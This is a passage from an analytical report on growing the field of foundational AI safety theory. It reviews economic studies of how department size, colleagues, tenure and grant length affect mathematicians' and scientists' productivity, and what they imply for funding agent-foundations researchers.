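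## Studies of how group size and colleagues affect mathematicians

Even if AI does more of the proving, theorists still rely on one another to choose problems, notice mistakes and train newcomers. Economists and physicists have measured how much colleagues matter to scientists, including mathematicians. Some counted the members of one university department as colleagues, while others counted a scientist's co-authors, wherever they work, or everybody in a field. A mathematician can have 20 colleagues in the department, 200 in the field and no co-authors, so a field can have critical mass by one count and lack it by another.

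### Larger departments

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, studied the groups of researchers that each British university entered in each subject for the 2008 national research assessment. Expert panels had graded the work, and Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a quality score with the formula that English funders used to allocate money. The formula counted world-leading work seven times as much as work with ordinary international recognition.

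Their model starts from the number of pairs in a group. Four people make 6 pairs and eight people make 28. If each person contributes *a* on average, and each pair adds *b* by talking and working together, a group of *N* people has a total strength of

*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2.

A group's quality, meaning its strength per person, at first rises linearly with the group's size. But each person can keep up with only a limited number of colleagues, so above a certain size, which Kenna and Berche call the upper critical mass, the group breaks into subgroups and quality rises more slowly or stops rising.

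The lower critical mass, which is half the upper one, is the size a group must reach before an extra researcher adds more to it than to a group above the upper critical mass. Suppose quality is 10 + 2*N* in a group of *N* people, for groups of up to 12, and stays at 34 in larger groups. An extra person then adds 34 to the strength of a large group, 52 to a group of ten and only 28 to a group of four. The lower critical mass in this example is about six people, half of 12.

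Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines to each subject and looked for the size at which they met:

| Subject | Groups | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass | Variation in quality explained by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 29% |
| Applied mathematics, including some theoretical physics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 | 74% |
| Physics, mostly experimental | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 | 53% |

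The result for applied mathematics barely changed when they used a later version of the funding formula or left out the two largest and best groups. In pure mathematics they found no change in slope. Quality rose gently with size across the whole range, at about the same rate as in large applied groups, so they inferred that every pure mathematics group was already "large". The smallest had four members, which gives an upper critical mass of four or fewer. This is a reasonable reading, but it assumes that the model holds for pure mathematics, where nobody observed the change in slope it predicts.

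Agent foundations is probably closest to pure mathematics, and research on trained networks is closer to applied mathematics. If these numbers carried over to foundational theory, CORAL's two researchers in 2025 would just about be enough by the standard for pure mathematics. By the standard for applied mathematics, the Alignment Research Center's four theorists would be too few and Timaeus's eight would be enough.

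However, the lower critical mass isn't a threshold for survival. Kenna and Berche describe smaller groups as vulnerable to extinction, but they used one year's grades and didn't track which groups closed. Quality doesn't jump at the lower critical mass either. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) say in *Academic research groups* that the lower critical mass can't be observed directly, and that several earlier studies based on citations found no sign of a critical mass. They also note that their "groups" are people in the same subject at the same university, who may not work on the same thing. Many respectable groups never reach even the upper critical mass. In *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the model to statistics and operational research, only five of 29 teams exceeded the upper critical mass of 18.

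It is also unclear whether size improves quality or quality leads to size, since a department that does well in the assessment gets more money and can hire more people. Kenna and Berche reply that if this were the main cause, quality would keep rising with size until it neared the maximum score, but it levels off well before that. This doesn't settle the matter, because departments also grow when they have many students to teach or belong to a rich university, and that kind of growth could explain why quality stops rising with size. Cambridge entered 141 physicists in 2008, while the best score went to Lancaster, which entered 26. Separating cause from effect would require changing the size of some departments for reasons unrelated to their quality.

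### Losing professors in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government did this in 1933, when it began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, counting everyone with the right to lecture as a professor. Work by those 41 had received almost half of the citations to the professors' work. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of its 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing at Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics there any more.

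Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to measure how much professors matter to doctoral students. The data cover all 690 people who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger compared how students' later careers changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed over the same years in departments that didn't. This removes any lasting difference between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract the best students. Waldinger measured the quality of a department by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers, and estimated what an increase of one standard deviation would do:

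| Outcome | All students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had at least one citation in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some show up decades after the students graduated. But they come from how good the professors were, and don't show that a department needs some minimum number of professors.

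Waldinger found a very different result for the professors who stayed. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed every mathematician, physicist and chemist at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost colleagues published about as much afterwards as one would expect from the departments that lost nobody. Neither the number of colleagues nor their quality made a measurable difference. Mathematicians published an average of 0.33 papers a year in the leading journals, and Waldinger could rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 0.035 papers a year from a one-point rise in their colleagues' average quality. The result was much the same for younger and older scientists, and after leaving out the chaotic years of 1933 and 1934. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports that even very good scientists had no effect on how much their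 local colleagues produced.

By contrast, physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, and chemists about 16.5%. The loss mattered only if the two had written together within the previous few years. The remaining scientist's output of papers written without the lost co-author also fell, so the co-author must have been helping with more than the joint papers. Most of these partnerships were between people at different universities, who kept in touch by letter. Waldinger couldn't make the same estimate for mathematicians, because they wrote together so rarely that only one of those who stayed had lost a co-author.

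In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes the contrast between students and professors to their contacts. Students depend on the people around them because they don't yet know anyone else, while an established professor has a network outside the university. This fits reports from people in AI safety that newcomers complain they can't find mentors. If the German results apply, a young theorist loses a great deal by learning from someone who isn't very good, and an experienced one can probably work almost anywhere as long as the right collaborators reply to them.

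This evidence is limited. The data stop in 1938, and a mathematician who had spent ten years alongside a great colleague might have drawn on their conversations for another five. In a field where results take longer than that, a study this short could miss most of the harm. The average mathematics department had about seven professors before the dismissals, so we can't tell from the study what would happen if a department of 50 lost ten. Theorists in AI safety also write together much more than German mathematicians did. Most of the field's main results, including logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, have more than one author. The figures for physicists and chemists, which suggest that losing a close collaborator hurts, may therefore be a better guide for these theorists.

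Waldinger's results for physicists are also hard to reconcile with those of Kenna and Berche. Both studies found that department size matters little in pure mathematics. But Kenna and Berche found that physicists benefit from each extra colleague until there are about 25 of them, while Waldinger found no benefit to physicists at all. Physics may have become more of a team activity in the 70 years between the two sets of data. The simpler explanation is that much of the British pattern comes from better departments growing larger. Waldinger's design, unlike theirs, deals with that problem, so his evidence deserves more weight where they disagree.

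### More mathematicians for the same number of posts

The collapse of the Soviet Union let researchers study what happens when mathematicians gain new colleagues. For decades the Soviet authorities had kept their mathematicians largely apart from the West, and the two communities had come to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for each American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) counts 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated once the barriers came down, 336 of them to the United States. Americans who worked on integral equations gained many excellent new colleagues, while American statisticians gained hardly any.

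One might expect the first American to do better, because the newcomers were very good and knew things that Americans didn't. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems, and Diaconis expected the two of them to solve it together.

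But the Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive than the others. They were less likely to write a highly influential paper, and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. The émigrés were equal in number to only about 1% of the more than 29,000 American mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's sample, but they were far more numerous in some specialities than in others.

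The explanation is that more mathematicians were competing for a "relatively fixed number of research jobs", according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). In the American Mathematical Society's survey for 1991–92, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached an unprecedented 12%.

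A small example shows how this limits the gain. Suppose a field has ten research posts, and each researcher writes one good paper a year. Three newcomers who would each write 1.5 take three of the posts, and the people they replace go to jobs that leave no time for research. The field's output rises from 10 papers a year to 11.5. With three additional posts for the newcomers, it would have risen to 14.5.

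Borjas and Doran found that the Soviet émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones that Americans didn't write, and found no evidence that the total had grown much. Students supervised by the émigrés did better over their careers than others from the same university, but students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

In American mathematics, each arrival made it harder for someone else to stay, whereas in the game where 20 mathematicians wait for one another to join a field, each one who joins makes the field more attractive to the rest.

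Training more theorists may therefore add little to foundational theory unless somebody also creates posts for them. If the number of posts stays the same, each graduate of Iliad's Fellowship who finds one takes it from another theorist or graduate, and the field gains only to the extent that the graduate is better than whoever misses out. That gain could still be worthwhile, particularly if Scott Garrabrant's role in logical induction is typical and a few people matter much more than the rest. But it is a reason to choose people well and doesn't support the idea that the only problem is too few researchers.

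The number of jobs in AI safety is less fixed than it was in American universities. Resolution plans to create dozens, and a group of promising recruits may persuade a funder to pay for more. Lionel Levine's volunteer mathematicians keep their university jobs, so they don't take anyone else's. American mathematics was also a mature subject, and many of the easier results had already been proved. In a field with perhaps 45 people, two theorists are much less likely to be racing to prove the same theorem.

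New positions might not remove all the competition, though. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that part of the damage came through journals. Mathematicians in a country that received few émigrés could still suffer if they published in the international journals now open to Soviet authors. Theorists in AI safety can put their work online without waiting for a journal, but they still need people to read it. Very few people can follow a new paper in infra-Bayesianism, and a second research group with its own difficult formalism would compete for many of the same readers.

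Borjas and Doran's results also depend on counting papers and citations. If Diaconis and Reshetikhin solved the problem and published the solution in one paper, the count would miss most of the value of solving it after 20 years of being stuck. Funders of foundational theory should care much more about whether anyone finds the right definition of an agent than about how many papers appear, so they could reasonably value new ideas from outside more highly than the study's counts would suggest.

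### How small fields have grown

Some small fields have created posts as well as attracted people. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015 and then joined Open Philanthropy, looked for examples with AI safety in mind. He concludes in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that most of the obvious ways of building a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, have been tried and often work.

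He studied bioethics most closely. Medical scandals and new techniques such as heart transplants raised ethical questions in the 1960s that most American doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations and other early funders spent roughly $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s, and one of the first centres, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. The schools needed people to teach those courses, so the field no longer depended only on its original funders for jobs.

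Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, grew through a more deliberate effort to place people in universities. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and raised money for a fellowship that let economists take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation later paid for programmes at leading law schools, which put pressure on other schools to start their own. The research was easy at first. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered having ideas for articles that a major law review accepted four days later.

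Medical schools and law courts don't need theorists of agents, and nobody in foundational theory gets a result in four days. AI companies or regulators might need such theorists if governments required mathematical evidence of safety before a system could be deployed. Without that requirement, the field will probably depend on philanthropists and public grants for longer than bioethics did.

Muehlhauser also describes two fields that stayed small for decades. Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both went to the public before they had done much technical work, and were rude about the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists, the people they most needed to recruit, responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser is very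 unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their main claims were doubtful. MIRI, by contrast, turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013.

These histories are suggestive at best. Muehlhauser picked cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good sources existed, and he calls all his accounts except the one of bioethics quick and impressionistic. He can't say how these fields would have done without the money. The cases do show that a field can start very small. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, began with a meeting of 26 people in 1938. It took about 40 years to become the dominant view in American and British policy, with a lot of luck and help from businesses that stood to gain from it.

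### Models of how fields grow

In 2006, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues used the mathematics of epidemics to model how fields grow, treating an idea as something that passes from person to person like an infection. In the simplest version, each member of a field recruits a certain number of people a year on average and has a certain chance of leaving. The field tends to grow if members recruit faster than they leave, and eventually dies out if they leave faster. Neither outcome depends on how many members the field has, so this version has no critical mass in the usual sense.

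Size still matters because a small field can die out through bad luck. If members recruit at a rate *r* and leave at a slower rate *d*, a field that starts with *n* people has a (*d*/*r*)^*n* chance of eventually disappearing. If 20% leave each year and recruitment is just above replacement, at 22%, the chance is about 1% for a field that starts with 45 members and 62% for one that starts with five. Faster recruitment helps a tiny field far more than a few extra members at the start. If recruitment rises to 40%, so that the field grows by about 20% a year as technical AI safety has, even a field of five has only a 3% chance of dying out.

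Real recruitment is more complicated. If people join only once they see enough others there, a large field recruits more per member than a small one, and a true threshold can appear. People also move between neighbouring subjects. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews a model in which a subfield gains people by training them or attracting them from elsewhere, and loses them when they retire or change subject.

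*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), from the same line of research as the epidemic model, describes how collaboration connects researchers in a field. Early in the field's history, they work in small, separate clusters. As more of them collaborate, the clusters join until most researchers belong to one connected network. This change can be sudden. In a very large network with random links, no cluster dominates while people have fewer than one collaborator each on average. At an average of 1.5, one cluster contains 58% of the people, and at two it contains 80%.

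These studies suggest that a small field might lack collaboration rather than people. For 45 theorists to have 1.5 collaborators each on average, only about 34 pairs would have to work together. A field could reach that threshold without hiring anyone, through joint projects among its existing members. But fields don't form links at random, and the ones in these studies, such as nanotechnology, had already grown large. Nobody knows how many other fields reached the same level of connection and then faded away. Progress may also cause collaboration, since two people may write a paper together because their subject has become clearer.

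### Too many papers

Growth can also slow a field's progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes a very large number of papers each year, the same famous works remain the most cited. Papers with new ideas have trouble getting published, read and cited unless their authors connect them to those works. A plausible reason is that readers with too much to read rely on works that everybody else already knows.

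Chu and Evans can't rule out the passage of time as the real cause, an important gap in their evidence that they acknowledge in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A young field may try many directions, settle on one that works, and grow as a result, in which case its famous works would stay famous because they were right.

Foundational theory is far from having too many papers to read. If 45 theorists each wrote three papers a year, a determined reader could get through them all by reading one every two or three days. AI could raise output beyond what anyone can read, even if the field gained no researchers. Theorists might then have to rely on reputation to decide what to read, which would put newcomers with unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage.

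### Which number matters when agendas differ

For theorists with different agendas, the most useful measure of group size is probably the number of people, wherever they work, who can build on each other's results. Department size matters least, because few of these theorists have a department and the best evidence on mathematicians suggests that losing local colleagues does little harm to established researchers. Newcomers are the exception, because they need good teachers.

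The size of the whole field matters for things that all the agendas share. A conference needs enough attendees, funders need somebody who can judge proposals, and a new theorist needs a choice of employers. But a count of 45 theorists overstates how much help any one of them can expect. If Nate Soares is right that research leaders' efforts can't be added together, most of the 45 can't speed up most of the others.

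In the same recruitment model, a field divided into small groups can lose most of its ideas while its total membership stays stable. Suppose the 45 theorists belong to nine agendas of five people each, and every agenda loses 20% of its members a year and recruits 22%. The field as a whole has only about a 1% chance of dying out, but each agenda has a 62% chance. On average, only three or four of the nine would survive.

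Losing these agendas would be serious if they were good ones, since a later researcher might have to start again from old papers. It would be less serious if people took what they had learned to another agenda. Some theorists, such as Vinayak Pathak and Paul Rapoport, have worked on more than one. The more easily people can apply what they learn on one agenda to another, the more sense it makes to treat foundational theory as one field.

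A researcher could measure this by recording who co-authors, corrects or uses whose work, and then checking what happens when someone leaves. The closure of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024 is an obvious first case, because several theorists lost their shared employer without necessarily ending their collaborations. There were too few of them for a statistical study like Waldinger's, but interviews could still establish which colleagues' absence made a difference.

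## Studies of secure posts and long grants

The usual argument for secure posts is that researchers who could lose their income at the next review will choose problems they can finish before it, and that some will leave research even though their work is going well. Nobody has measured either effect among AI safety theorists, but economists have looked for both among biologists, American professors and Soviet scientists.

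### Patient funding for biologists

Most academic biologists in the United States depend for funding on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Its standard grant pays for a particular project for three to five years, and a scientist with disappointing early results will struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people instead of projects. It appointed its investigators for five years at a time, was fairly lenient at the first review, and gave anyone it dropped about two more years of funding.

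Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them. They then gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices and compared how output changed in the two groups.

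By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The second figure is larger because the chance that any one paper reached the top 1% also rose, by about 40%. The investigators also moved into newer subjects and had more failures, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier ones. Some of those failures come from writing more papers, but bigger risks would also be expected to lead to more failures. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that for people to try new directions, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

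The main worry is selection. HHMI's reviewers were looking for people about to do something important, and they could consider things missing from a publication record, such as an unpublished result or a promising new method. If they were any good at this, the people they chose would have done better than their peers on ordinary grants too. Weighting people by their past records can't remove that advantage. HHMI also brought more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from its patience.

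HHMI investigators knew they would not be penalized for two bad years, but they also knew they would be reviewed again, so HHMI is not an example of a job for life.

### Before and after tenure

Tenure is much closer to a permanent guarantee. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 fields who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates climbed steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. In ten of the fields, most of which work through laboratories, they then stayed near the peak. They fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where most people published less after tenure than before it, although very few stopped altogether. Giorgio Tripodi suggests in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce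 less impactful work* that teams and steady funding may keep a laboratory productive, while research in mathematics depends more on the individual.

The change in output follows tenure more closely than age. It looks the same for people who got tenure six years after their doctorate and people who waited 14. Tripodi and colleagues found no comparable change in output among people with similar American doctorates who worked in Europe or in US government laboratories.

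The share of papers in the top 5% by citations for their subfield and year also fell after tenure, as did the number of such papers per person. Part of this fall may not reflect a real change, because universities give tenure to people who have recently done well. Suppose every academic has a 10% chance each year of writing a highly cited paper, both before and after tenure, and universities promote only those who have done so at least once in the past five years. The people they promote will average 1.2 years with a highly cited paper in the five before tenure and 0.5 in the five after, even though their chance each year is still 10%.

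Tripodi and colleagues found that academics tended to write their most cited paper before tenure and their most novel one after. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that are rarely cited together. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Among those who took up a new topic, papers on it were more likely to be highly cited than their later papers on old topics.

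Defenders of tenure say it exists roughly to allow more exploration with fewer hits, but the increase in novelty is small. When Tripodi and colleagues compared each person's papers before and after tenure, the chance that a paper was novel rose by 1.6 percentage points after allowing for subfield, or 0.7 after allowing for the journal instead. The increase was also gradual, with no obvious jump at tenure, so it may have little to do with job security. Biocompare's *As Scientists Age, Disruptive Ideas Fade* describes another study, in which scientists produced more new combinations of old ideas and less work that displaced what came before as they got older. Tenured academics might therefore have become more "novel" in this sense whatever job they held.

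The fall in mathematicians' output is the result closest to foundational theory, but it has several possible explanations. Tenured mathematicians may work less hard, spend more time on committees, or attempt harder problems. Counting papers can't distinguish between these explanations, and five years is a short time to judge work on harder problems. If a mathematician began a seven-year project after getting tenure, these data would show only a drop in output.

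### When the money stops, and when it arrives

Job security might affect whether people remain researchers more than it affects what they study. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed for more than 30 days before the agency renewed them. They linked university payments to tax records and compared what happened to people in these laboratories and to people whose funding continued without a break.

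In laboratories with only one major grant, the funding gap raised the chance that someone would have no job in the United States by three percentage points, a 40% increase from roughly 7.5%. About half of those who lost work because of the gap seem to have left the country permanently, and they were far less likely to publish again. Staff who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than people whose funding had continued. The professors in charge and laboratories with a second grant were mostly unaffected.

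NIH had decided that all of these projects deserved more money, so the gaps delayed work without weeding out bad research, and some trained people didn't come back.

Ina Ganguli studied the opposite situation, in which scientists with almost no funding received a little money. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, government funding for science nearly disappeared, and some scientists received no salary for months. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, which was about a year's salary. Any scientist who had published three papers in approved journals since 1988 could get one by applying and declaring a low income. Applicants also had to promise to spend most of the year on research, but nobody checked whether they did.

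Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the publication rule as a natural experiment. Imagine two similar physicists in Moscow who each published two papers in 1992. One had published an earlier paper in 1988 and qualified for the grant. The other's earlier paper came out in 1987, so that physicist did not. By comparing many people on either side of this line, Ganguli estimated what the grant did for those who received it:

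| Outcome | Scientists who just missed the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers published, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing at all, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

These effects are enormous for $500, and their exact sizes are uncertain. Many people who qualified never applied, and the original applications no longer exist, so Ganguli had to match names against lists of grantees. Narrowly qualifying therefore raised the recorded chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage points. Estimating the effect of the grant itself requires dividing the difference in output by 0.15, which also multiplies any error by almost seven. A simpler comparison without this division gives a smaller estimate that is easier to trust. Scientists who just qualified published about 20% more per year after 1993 than those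 who just missed, whether or not they took the money.

Outside Moscow, the grant kept many people in science. It had no measurable effect on whether scientists in Moscow stayed, where the money bought less and they had better jobs to leave for and more chance of other funding. In the published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ganguli concludes that grants can achieve a lot where funding is scarce relative to the number of skilled people. Earlier studies had found that grants made almost no difference, but they looked mostly at rich countries, where a scientist who misses one grant can usually get another.

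Soros's grants provided a year's salary rather than a secure post, so they aren't evidence on whether a ten-year grant is better than a two-year one. They suggest that a short period of funding at the right moment can have benefits that last for years, just as the gap in NIH funding did lasting harm. This is encouraging for funders with small budgets. At CORAL's spending rate of about $200,000 a year per researcher, supporting one theorist for a month between grants would cost about $17,000.

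### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

People who argue for long-horizon work in mathematics often mention Andrew Wiles. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. It had been open for more than 350 years when Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, after working on it in secret for seven years. According to the Abel Prize (2016) biography, he feared the attention would distract him and told only his wife. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and a former student, Richard Taylor, got around in September 1994.

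Wiles had about as much job security as a mathematician can have. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) describes him as a Princeton professor who worked on the proof in his attic. He didn't have to tell a funder what he was doing or show results every month.

But he didn't use that freedom to work on Fermat from the beginning. In Plus' *Very old problem turns 30*, Wiles recalls deciding as a young professional that the problem wasn't worth working on because it probably wouldn't produce results. He changed his mind in the mid-1980s, when Gerhard Frey, Jean-Pierre Serre and Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from another conjecture, in an area Wiles knew well. He then dropped everything else. A secure post allowed him to spend seven years on the problem, but he started because of their result, and researchers looking for a definition of "agent"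 have no equivalent result to start from.

We also know the story because it ended well. If 100 tenured mathematicians each spent seven years in an attic on a problem they had a 1% chance of solving, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success, and most people would hear only about those who succeeded. It is just as easy to find an example for the opposite view. Yitang Zhang was a lecturer without tenure at the University of New Hampshire when, in 2013, he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. He had earlier kept the accounts for a sandwich shop. His success does not show that mathematicians do better work without secure posts.

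### The case against security

A secure post can protect a line of research that has stopped producing results. In an ordinary field this wastes some salaries, but foundational theory in AI safety has a deadline, and five years on a dead end might be most of the time available. A critic of secure posts would fund people for a year or two, review their results, and move the money to whatever looks best.

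Whether this works depends on how well anyone can judge unfinished theory. Suppose that one line of research in five would succeed after six years, the rest never would, and a funder can pay for 60 years of salary. Ten six-year grants would produce two successes on average. The alternative is to review each line after two years and pay for the other four only if it passes:

| Review after two years | Good lines that pass | Hopeless lines that pass | Expected successes |
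|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 20% | 3.2 |
| No better than chance | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Biased towards easy results | 30% | 50% | 0.9 |

Short grants with a good review do clearly better than long grants, because the review frees money to start about 18 lines of research instead of ten. A review no better than chance does worse than no review, because it ends half the good lines just as they are starting to make progress. If reviewers reward quick, visible results, as John Wentworth thinks they do, short grants do even worse.

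Reviewers probably don't judge foundational theory very accurately. Evaluators disagreed about AFFINE's algorithm project, and at MIRI even Nate Soares's sense of progress was unreliable. A funder would learn more from a two-year review in a subject like infra-Bayesianism, which has definitions and a series of theorems to aim for.

The critic is also wrong to assume that ending a line of research means ceasing to pay the researcher. HHMI commits to funding a person, who is free to change subject. This may even speed up changes of direction. A theorist on a one-year grant who realises in month eight that the idea is wrong has to admit it in the next application, while someone with four years of salary left can start on something else.

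Nearly all the academics in the study by Tripodi and colleagues kept working on at least one topic from before tenure. Among those who also had a new topic, the old topics produced fewer highly cited papers than the new ones. This is some evidence that secure researchers stay with a subject after their best work on it is done. The evidence isn't strong, because the study doesn't show whether academics without security would have moved on sooner. New topics could also look better than they are, because people are more likely to stay with a good one long enough to publish.

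The idea that tenured people stop working has less support, since hardly any of them stopped publishing. However, universities had watched most of these people for years before giving them tenure, and HHMI also chose scientists with impressive records. Neither study shows what would happen if a funder gave ten years of salary to someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship. Funders therefore have the best evidence about the people who need security least, because in the study by Tham and colleagues, professors got through funding gaps unharmed while junior staff left.

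The deadline is a better argument for choosing shorter problems than for offering shorter posts. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive before a two-year grant awarded today runs out. In that case hardly any six-year project is worth starting, however the funder pays for it, unless AI can finish it. If Ege Erdil's median of 2040 is right, there is time for two six-year attempts in a row. A funder who can't tell which forecast to believe could promise several years of salary and expect the theorist to change plans as the forecasts change. The promised money can't go to anyone else, but that matters less when good candidates are scarce.

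Short grants also use up time that a field with a deadline can't spare. If finding the next grant takes two months, a theorist loses about 17% of their time on one-year grants and about 3% on five-year grants. Abram Demski's search for funding after leaving MIRI suggests that two months isn't an exaggeration.

### From universities to charities

Nearly all the scientists in the HHMI study had university jobs, including those on NIH grants. If their projects failed, they could have lost research money and perhaps some staff, but many would have kept their posts. An independent theorist whose grant ends can lose their whole salary. The comparison between HHMI and NIH may therefore understate how much patient funding would help theorists without such posts. It may also overstate the benefit, because a biologist can use extra money to buy equipment and hire people to run more experiments, while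 a theorist mostly gets more time to think.

Citations are also a worse measure for theory than for biology, where thousands of people could notice a good paper and use it.

Theorists paid from a single grant resemble the junior staff of a one-grant laboratory more than its professor in their exposure to funding gaps. Grants for AI safety theory now usually last between a few months and two years, so they face this risk often. They have better alternatives than most laboratory staff, since a mathematician who gives up on agent foundations can probably find well-paid work in software or at an AI company. These alternatives make a gap easier for the theorist to bear, but they also make the field more likely to lose that person. Soviet scientists in Moscow also had better alternatives, and a year's salary did not measurably change how many of them stayed in science. A funder competing with AI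 companies may have to pay much more than subsistence, or find people willing to take a lower salary to do this work.

A charity also has to be able to keep its promise. HHMI can plan years ahead because it has a very large endowment. If a foundation depends on one living donor, that donor can change their mind, and an institute can change its strategy, as MIRI did when its theorists had supposedly permanent posts. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros was cutting back the foundation behind the Soviet grants just over three years after setting it up. He had always meant it as a stop-gap until other donors provided something more permanent, but they had not.

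A long grant is safest when the funder already holds all the money. At CORAL's rate of spending, supporting one theorist for ten years this way would take about $2 million in advance. A cheaper option would be to guarantee two years' notice before any salary ends, as HHMI did for the people it dropped. This would require about $400,000 per person in reserves and give the theorist two years to finish the work or find another funder.
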